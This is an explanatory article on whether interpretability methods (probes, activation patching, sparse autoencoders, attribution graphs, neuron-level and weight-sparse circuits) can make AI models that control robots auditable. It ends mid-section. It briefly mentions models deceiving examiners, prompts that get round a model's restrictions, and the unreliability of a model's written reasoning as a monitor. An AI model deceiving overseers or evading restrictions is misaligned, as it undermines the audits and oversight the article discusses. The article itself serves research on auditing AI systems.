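# Can a Language Model's Decisions Be Made Inspectable Enough to Trust It with Physical Control?

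## Language models that move machines, and what an audit must show

Large language models are neural networks trained to continue text. Since the early 2020s, engineers have also used them to control machines. A model takes in an instruction and a camera image, and a robot arm or a humanoid moves as a result. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights, billions of internal numbers, until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the rules the model follows. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

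*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. The gap may leave a chatbot's wrong answer unexplained, but a robot's wrong output is a movement, which may hurt someone before anyone checks the logs. This is why there is interest in audits, which are examinations by someone other than the builder that establish why a model acted as it did, or whether it will act safely.

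### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first replaces each token with a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers then reads these numbers and adds to them. The running list at each token's position is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts.

The attention part moves information between positions. In "The cup is hot, so pass it slowly", attention can carry what the model has computed at "cup" and "hot" forward to the position of "it". The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It contains many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a number that depends on that sum. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. The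 program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

All the numbers that arise along the way are activations. The weights stay fixed once training is over, while the activations differ with every input. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, gives the update that one layer makes to the residual stream $x$ as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{attention}(x_l) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x_l + \mathrm{attention}(x_l)\big)$$

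Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream's content at any depth is the sum of what all the earlier parts put in. An investigator can therefore ask how much a given part contributed.

Anyone who holds the model can record every activation, but it is hard to work out what the activations represent. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes MLP neurons as densely entangled, with each one firing for unrelated inputs. That is the common view, though some researchers dispute how entangled the neurons are.

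### Two ways to put a model in charge of a machine

A language model can control a machine by acting as a planner. It takes in a goal, often with a video feed, and writes instructions or code that other software uses to move the motors. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) gives two well-known examples. In SayCan, the model selects from skills the robot already has, and in Code as Policies, it writes a program that calls functions for perception and control.

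Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is a current planner. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers declare the robot's lower-level controls as tools for the model to call. In their demonstration, the model gets Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to fetch a snack by calling Spot's own functions for walking and moving its arm. Some companies don't use a language model while the machine is running. 钛媒体's *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*, a Chinese trade column from October 2026, reports one such case, as told by the founder of the automation start-up MicroFactory, in which the founder's team used general language models to produce a customer's control scheme and dedicated programs to do the work itself.

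The alternative is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements itself, as lists of positions or joint angles. These are considerably harder for an examiner to interpret than a planner's commands, which are words or code that a person can read and a program can check before anything moves. But even a readable command such as "Grasp the bottle" leaves the grip, the path and the force to lower-level software, and it doesn't reveal why the model chose the bottle.

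Many systems stack a planner on top of a VLA. Google DeepMind released a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial of it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picks metal brackets out of bulk bins and places them in containers in the order the production line needs. The ER model keeps track of the task while the VLA moves the arms and hands. The robot succeeded at 96% of the task, but this is a proof of concept, and the companies have not disclosed how many attempts the figure covers. Other VLAs already do paid work. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that its VLA, running in live warehouses, halved the number of times people had to step in because of the robot.

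*Physical AI* describes the template that almost every current VLA follows. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens. A vision-language backbone, in open models usually a transformer with 2 to 7 billion weights, processes those tokens together with the instruction. An output module then produces the movement. In early VLAs such as RT-2, the backbone also served as the output module. The designers divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps, and the model output each movement as a string of whole numbers. Most newer designs add an action expert, a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal state into movements. In π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, a backbone with 3 billion weights feeds an action expert with 300 million.

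The expert typically starts from random numbers and adjusts them over a few steps into a chunk, a short sequence of suitable movements. Predicting the whole chunk at once makes the motion smoother, limits the build-up of errors and lets one run of the model cover many control steps.

This layout makes any movement harder to explain. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, point out that the action expert receives the images and the instruction only through the backbone. Information may therefore be present in the backbone's activations and never reach the motors. An investigator who examines only the backbone, where most tools for language models apply directly, has traced only part of the path from input to movement.

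### How investigators test a guess about the inside

Suppose a vision-language-action model (VLA) drives a robot arm at a kitchen counter, and someone tells it to hand over a cup. The arm lifts the cup, swings it across and slows down just short of the person's fingers. The builder guesses that the arm slows because the model detects the hand. Another possibility is that every handover in the training data ended slowly, so the arm slows at that point of the swing whether or not a hand is there. Both explanations predict the same movement when a hand is present.

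A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. The investigator records the activations in a few thousand scenes, some with a hand in reach and some without, and trains the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues stress that it takes much care to decide what the presence of information alone shows.

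In ablation, the investigator switches off part of the network, or fixes it at its average value, and runs the model again. If the arm no longer slows, that part mattered somehow, but it may have no specific connection to hands, since damage to a network can also upset unrelated behaviour. If the arm still slows, the part may still have played a role, because another part may have been doing the same job.

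Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether they cause a behaviour. Wulff and Cangelosi lay out the procedure for a VLA's action expert. For the cup, the "clean" run would have the hand in place, and the "corrupted" run would have the same scene and the same instruction but no hand. The investigator saves the activations from both, then repeats the corrupted run with a single change: at one chosen layer and position, the clean activation replaces the corrupted one. If the arm now slows down in front of empty air, that location carries the information that produces the slowing. The effect at layer $l$ is

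$$\mathrm{effect}(l) = M(\text{corrupted run with the clean activation at } l) - M(\text{corrupted run})$$

where $M$ is any single number that describes the output, such as the arm's speed. Wulff and Cangelosi corrupt the instruction, not the scene, and they are careful about what follows: the method can establish whether and where language influences an action, but not whether the model interprets the language correctly.

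Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change what it does. If some pattern of activations seems to stand for "hand nearby", an investigator can add that pattern when the kitchen is empty and see whether the arm slows. The best-known case involves a chatbot, Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount how Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and forced it to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the pattern can change what the model says, but weaker evidence about what the pattern does in ordinary conversation, where it never reaches that level by itself.

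### What an audit has to establish

An audit of physical control has four requirements to meet, and the tools above bear on them unequally.

The explanation has to be faithful, not just plausible, meaning that it must describe the computation the model performs. "It slowed because of the hand" is plausible under both guesses about the cup, and only an intervention such as patching can show which guess is right. Reasons that the model writes out may also be plausible without being faithful. OpenAI currently finds such text useful for monitoring but considers full reliance on it brittle.

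An audit's explanation of an action also has to be complete enough to rule out any other cause. OpenAI applies a strict test of this in small cases. It isolates a circuit, a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour. The circuit must still do the task when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model must fail when they delete the circuit. One circuit that passed uses two neurons and a few other parts to pick the right quotation mark to close a string of Python code.

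Suppose a hand-detecting circuit in the kitchen arm passes both checks. Another part of the network might still speed the arm up whenever the person wears red sleeves, because of a quirk in the training data, and no test without red sleeves would expose it. Completeness is therefore a claim about everything the explanation leaves out, which probably makes it the hardest of the four to meet. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

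Time also limits how a robot's decisions can be explained while it is moving. *Physical AI* reports that the action module of GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoids, runs at 120 cycles a second, which leaves about 8 milliseconds per cycle. Activation patching needs a full extra run for every location tested. The corresponding module in the later GR00T N1.7 has 32 layers, so testing one position in each layer takes 32 extra runs. A probe needs little enough computation to run alongside the model, but it explains much less. An explanation meant to stop a movement must arrive before the arm completes it, whereas an accident investigator can wait weeks.

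Finally, the audit's result has to let an examiner decide whether the machine may run. An accurate diagram of several hundred interacting parts can still leave a safety inspector unable to make that decision. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, observes that current methods rarely connect understanding to action. The paper sets out a research agenda for a system that would do so. Experts who know kitchens or factories, but not neural networks, would question a model, get answers in their own terms and order corrections, and the system would predict the side effects. Even with a working tool of this kind, someone would have to decide beforehand which findings are bad enough to keep the machine switched off.

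How demanding these requirements are depends on whether the audit is meant to explain a single past decision or to clear a model for future use. After a spill, an investigator has one scene and one movement to explain, and can rerun the model as often as necessary if the operator kept the inputs. With most recent VLAs, the operator must also have kept the random numbers from which the action expert started, or the rerun may produce a different movement. Clearing a model for future use requires a claim about scenes that nobody has seen yet. Even a flawless explanation of why the arm slowed in one scene doesn't establish what it will do with a gloved hand, or a child's hand in poor light.

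Clearance also applies only to the version of a model that was examined. 宋 reports that the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, credits a few weeks of further training with a marked improvement in the factory robot's performance. Further training changes the weights, so clearance given before those weeks would not have covered the model that was put to work.

Researchers and engineers disagree about how to build a machine that an examiner could responsibly approve. Some want to reverse-engineer trained models, tracing circuits until they can see what caused an action. Others would build models whose parts people can read from the start, and accept some loss of ability. A third group would not let the language model control the motors directly, and would leave movement to a controller small enough to check. Some researchers expect to understand large models only partially,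 and would use what they learn as one kind of evidence alongside tests of behaviour. Others would judge the machine entirely from outside, by the tests it passes and the limits that other equipment enforces on it.

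## Reverse-engineering a model after it is trained

The most ambitious way to make a model inspectable is to take a trained model that already works and figure out, part by part, what it computes. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known case for trying. Amodei argues that developers can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out, because language models are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from the researcher Chris Olah.

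On this view, tests from outside find faults one at a time. Developers learn that a prompt gets round a model's restrictions only when somebody tries it, whereas seeing the mechanism might let them block all such prompts at once. Behaviour is an even worse guide when the suspected fault is deception, and Amodei compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also lists safety-critical settings among the places where AI goes unused because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour. An examiner who could see the kitchen arm's whole mechanism could find the part that responds to red sleeves, even if no tester had thought of them.

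Amodei's long-run aim is an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably catch a wide range of problems and that developers would repeat as they corrected the model. He would "bet strongly" on the field getting there within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic a nearer goal, which was not a forecast, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before anyone could examine them properly. In the same essay he calls for more interpretability research, which he expects to give Anthropic a commercial advantage. 2027 is now weeks away, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved its main effort from full understanding to work with nearer uses in safety.

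### Superposition

Before 2020, researchers studying image-recognition networks found neurons that detected wheels, and a neuron that detected cars partly from the activity of wheel neurons in earlier layers. The circuit was small enough for a person to follow in full. When Anthropic's founders began studying language models in 2021, some neurons were just as clear, Amodei recalls, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

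The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer for lay readers, shows how two neurons could represent five concepts instead of two if each concept is a combination of activation levels. For example, neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 means "dog", while A at 1 with B at 0.5 means "apple". Neither neuron then has a meaning of its own, and the network can confuse concepts that occur together, since "dog" and "heart" at the same moment may add up to the pattern for "apple".

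The trade improves in larger networks. A list of $n$ numbers can represent only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can represent vastly more that are nearly at right angles. These near-right angles are good enough as long as few concepts are active at once, because the small overlaps then seldom add up to much. In an early Anthropic experiment described in the same explainer, a tiny network had to store 400 features with only 30 neurons.

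If the hypothesis is right, labelling neurons is mostly wasted effort. An investigator first has to find the overlapping directions.

### From sparse autoencoders to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to find those directions. It takes the activations $x$ from one place in the model and rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

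Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on this input (never below zero), and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features fail to capture. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with each active feature and so pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Raising it shortens the list of active features, which makes the list easier to take in but leaves more out. The objective doesn't measure whether a feature stands for something a person can name, so researchers check this afterwards, mainly by looking at the texts that activate the feature most.

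Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the technique to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of the model, and found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. If so, the largest SAE covered at most about 3% of them.

An SAE yields an inventory of what is present at one point in a model, with no account of how it got there. A transcoder goes further by imitating a layer's computation: it takes what enters an MLP and learns to predict what comes out, again through a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature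 activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

where each matrix $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what the features of one layer write to another. Training minimises the gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Letting features write to many layers keeps circuits short, because a concept that matters throughout the model doesn't have to reappear as a new feature in layer after layer.

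Substituting these features for all the MLPs gives a replacement model that can run by itself but only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which were limited to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. They record its error at each point and add it back as a fixed quantity. They also reuse the attention patterns from the original run, which set how much each position draws on the others. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may do so by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues liken it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

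With attention held fixed, influence between features reduces to arithmetic. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between them. The total input to $t$ is the sum of such contributions:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If this total passes a threshold, $t$ becomes active. An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each arrow's weight is the size of one contribution.

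About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm calculates how much each node and arrow affects the output, directly or indirectly, and removes the least influential. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and accounts for about four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph did. It may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People then group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

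### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million cross-layer features. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

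In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming some capital, and these combine with the Texas features to activate features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut alongside these two steps, so they are only part of how the model reaches its answer.

The graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers checked it against the original model. They set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their usual value. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model output the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model output something that wasn't a capital.

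In the most telling test, the researchers swapped the features for one state with those for another. They found a set of California features using a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. The last step must depend on the features for the state. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

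The method also revealed planning that is not visible in the model's text. When the model was asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. Interventions on those features at the line break changed the likely final word, while the same interventions at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. If a model controlled a physical machine, a safety engineer would want to detect plans that form before any output appears.

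However, the published successes are a selection. The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even the published cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Someone investigating a spilled cup has to explain that particular spill and can't switch to a case with a clearer graph, as a researcher can.

Some of the gaps come from the method itself. The graph includes error terms whose influence nobody can interpret. The method also takes its attention patterns from the original run, so the graph can trace information that moved from one position to another but can't explain why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when they had a model abbreviate a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly helped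 direct attention. If a robot has to choose between two cups, an examiner may mostly want to know why the model attended to what it did.

The labels on features can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which reports preliminary findings from May, describes two features that both appear to mean "green" and are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature feeds features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. The team then assembled ten groups of similarly confusing features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. Given only the texts that activate each feature, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. Its score improved to 0.355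 when it was also told which later features each one feeds and which words each one makes more likely. The team chose these groups to be confusing, so ordinary features may be easier to tell apart, but an auditor looking for the cause of one bad action may face a group like these.

### The return to neurons

All these methods put a second network in place of the one that runs the machine. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks: the second network leaves errors that nobody can interpret, its features sometimes split or absorb one another, and following a model through training takes extra computation. That extra computation would fall on any robot maker that keeps training a model after an audit, as the makers of Apollo 2 did.

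Neurons have none of these problems, since they are parts of the model itself. What a neuron does to the rest of the network is also easy to state. It adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so an MLP's whole output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

The input changes only the amounts $a_i$, not the vectors $w_i$. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on safety uses, therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. In many current models the activation can also be negative, and the neuron then adds the opposite of its vector. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately.

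One argument for going back to neurons is that a behaviour can depend on very few of them. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". They estimated how much each neuron influenced the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verbs, then kept the most influential neurons and fixed the rest at their average values. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and a circuit of about 200 passed the tests almost perfectly. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller. They argue that much earlier work missed this because it looked at the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been mixed together and the measured circuits are about a hundred times larger.

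They also repeated the city, state and capital task on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Small sets of neurons corresponded to single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. This reproduced, with no extra training, a result that had needed 30 million specially trained features in another model.

A small circuit is of little use if each of its neurons represents many different things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer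 models. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from there. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This combination would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the neuron after training.

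*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring what a neuron adds to the stream rather than what makes it fire. The measurement uses the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) for identifying the concepts a model is ready to put into words. For example, one Llama neuron fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases it adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

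This greatly weakens the complaint that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but the shared output also loses information. An auditor who saw only that a neuron had added "John" couldn't tell which of the two facts the model was recalling.

Labels also have to predict something. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents experiment on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

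- Given a description, a second model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
- From the descriptions, models wrote texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a body of 10 billion tokens.

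The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text is an easy contrast. A description that said "Colorado" would separate most passages about Colorado from most other writing, even if it missed what the neuron does. The repair test is more demanding because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues find that these account for most of the neurons' effect. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced that the site had published 8.6 million neurons from nine models for others to browse.

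### What remains of superposition

Cammarata argues not only that neurons are readable, but also that the evidence for superposition was misread from the start. The leading early example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image network. A car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. InceptionV1's last layer had also looked too mixed to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

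Researchers at Anthropic who still hold the hypothesis have looked for the effects it predicts in the connections between features. Features in different layers can affect each other only through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from August 2026, argues that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would therefore be tangled. Some would be interference weights, which are accidental by-products of fitting so many features into so few dimensions and are useless or harmful to the model.

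The team trained a one-layer transformer and found a misleading weight in it. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the weights like a program would take this connection for a rule, but whenever it affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Written out as connections between features, tokens and outputs, the model's 2.9 million weights become about 331 million. The team could delete the least effective 70% of these with almost no loss of performance, but the useful connections that remained still outnumbered the model's original weights.

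This concerns connections in a tiny model and uses transcoder features, not neurons, so it doesn't directly refute Cammarata. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position that could fit both sides, with something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, which the network would probably gain little by correcting. A method that breaks a model's weights into simpler parts also found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas heavy superposition should produce more. If Linsefors is right, an examiner could trust a neuron's label and still be wrong about what the neuron influences.

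Another objection is that a neuron that behaves as its label describes on ordinary text may do something else on gibberish. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for Goodfire's tests to be run on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. For a robot, the equivalent would be a scene unlike any in training, where an operator would most want the label to hold.

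### From readable parts to a decision

Even if every neuron had one clear job, an examiner would still have to work out how the neurons combine. The one-layer transformer shows why. In one example, it has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding "E" after "IN". It scores each possible token by adding the contributions of three routes. The direct route from the current token gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the MLP route to "ATION". The model still gets the right answer because "E" is the only token that all three routes score fairly high. An examiner who read each route separately would get three wrong answers.

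Larger models add up far more than three contributions. Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. They could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested, at each step, while the model's prediction error rose only 2.9%. The test excluded one expert that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise and measured how many neurons 23 open models need. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The number also rises in the other three families of models without experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

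An examiner also can't assume that the meanings of a model's parts add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors in which each vector alone steers a model towards its own task, but their sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task. A single vector could also produce four different behaviours at four different strengths. These results show that an examiner has to run the model to check what a combination of parts does, rather than infer it from their labels. They don't show that a model's own neurons combine this way, because Hewitt optimised the vectors to produce this effect.

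These studies also don't explain attention. The neurons they examine are all in the MLPs, and the tracing method of Arora and colleagues holds attention patterns fixed, as attribution graphs do. Facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

The 100 or so neurons that control a verb and the 286,000 that Gemma 3 needs for a token are counts of different things. Arora and colleagues compared two possible outputs and looked only for neurons that favor one over the other, so they could ignore any that affect both equally. An accident investigator can often do the same by asking why the arm kept its speed when it should have slowed. Someone deciding whether the arm may run at all has no such pair to compare, so any neuron left out of the small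 circuit might matter.

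## Training language models with few connections

A large ordinary model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token, and each neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) propose changing the model instead of improving the tools for reading it. They train transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, which a person can follow one by one.

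OpenAI's researchers argue that SAEs and attribution graphs produce tidy circuits by packing complicated computations into features, so the circuits may partly reflect the tools' abstractions. In a weight-sparse transformer, the parts of a circuit are the model's own neurons and weights. OpenAI calls the project a "very ambitious bet".

### Forcing most weights to zero

The models are small transformers, most with eight layers, that learn to continue Python code. Training starts with all the weights free to take any value. After each step, the program ranks the entries of every weight matrix by size, keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero:

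$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the ordinary training update, and $\mathrm{Top}_k$ keeps the $k$ entries furthest from zero. The number $k$ shrinks steadily over the first half of training, until the sparsest models have about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. Each step still updates the zeroed weights, so a zeroed weight can return if it becomes large enough to displace another.

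A model with so few connections can't easily use a concept that is spread over many places. For example, a neuron that depends on the type of a quotation mark can read only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the list). Training therefore tends to produce models that keep that information in one channel.

Gao and colleagues also limit the activations mildly, keeping only the largest quarter of them at each point in the network. Stricter limits made the trade-off between ability and readability worse. The model keeps one dense component, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow which.

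### Cutting out a circuit

To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, the model must close a string with the right type of quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the code defined the variable as a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

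They divide the model very finely. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node $i$ gets a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. A node outside the circuit keeps its average activation $\bar{x}_i$ over the training text, whatever the input:

$$x_i \rightarrow m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

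A separate round of training then adjusts only the masks, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope that training can use, so the researchers substitute the slope of a smooth curve. They take the smallest circuit they can find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They count every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes as an edge, and measure readability by the average number of edges across the 20 tasks.

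Fixing nodes at their averages is a stricter test than activation patching between two similar prompts. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them would not disturb the part of the model that carries the name, so the resulting circuit could omit that part. An average over all training text contains no particular name, so a circuit must include that part to pass the test.

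The circuits also pass the deletion test described earlier, though the researchers consider mean ablation an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but argues that the extracted circuits may not match what the model computes.

### Closing a string

The clearest circuit, for quotation marks, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses an attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value at each position. The head compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, then outputs an average of their values, weighted towards the positions whose keys match best.

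At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP computes two numbers, a detector that is positive for either type of mark and a classifier that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is always roughly the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the classifier's value forward. The model then outputs a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

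Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings in their task. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges in total. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 are few enough for an examiner to check. But some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the description is more reliable within the task than outside it.

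### A fault predicted from a circuit

In another task, the model has to close a list with "]", or with "]]" if the list is inside another list. It does this by taking an average, whereas a programmer would count the open brackets.

Each opening bracket puts a signal of strength $v$ into the residual stream. An attention head in an early layer has a query close to zero, so no position matches better than any other, and the head outputs a plain average over the $n$ tokens so far. If $m$ of these tokens are opening brackets, the result is

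$$d \approx \frac{m\,v}{n}$$

$d$ is larger in a nested list than in a flat one. A second head uses $d$ as its query and has an attention sink, a fixed alternative that absorbs its attention unless $d$ is large enough. If $d$ is large enough, the model outputs "]]".

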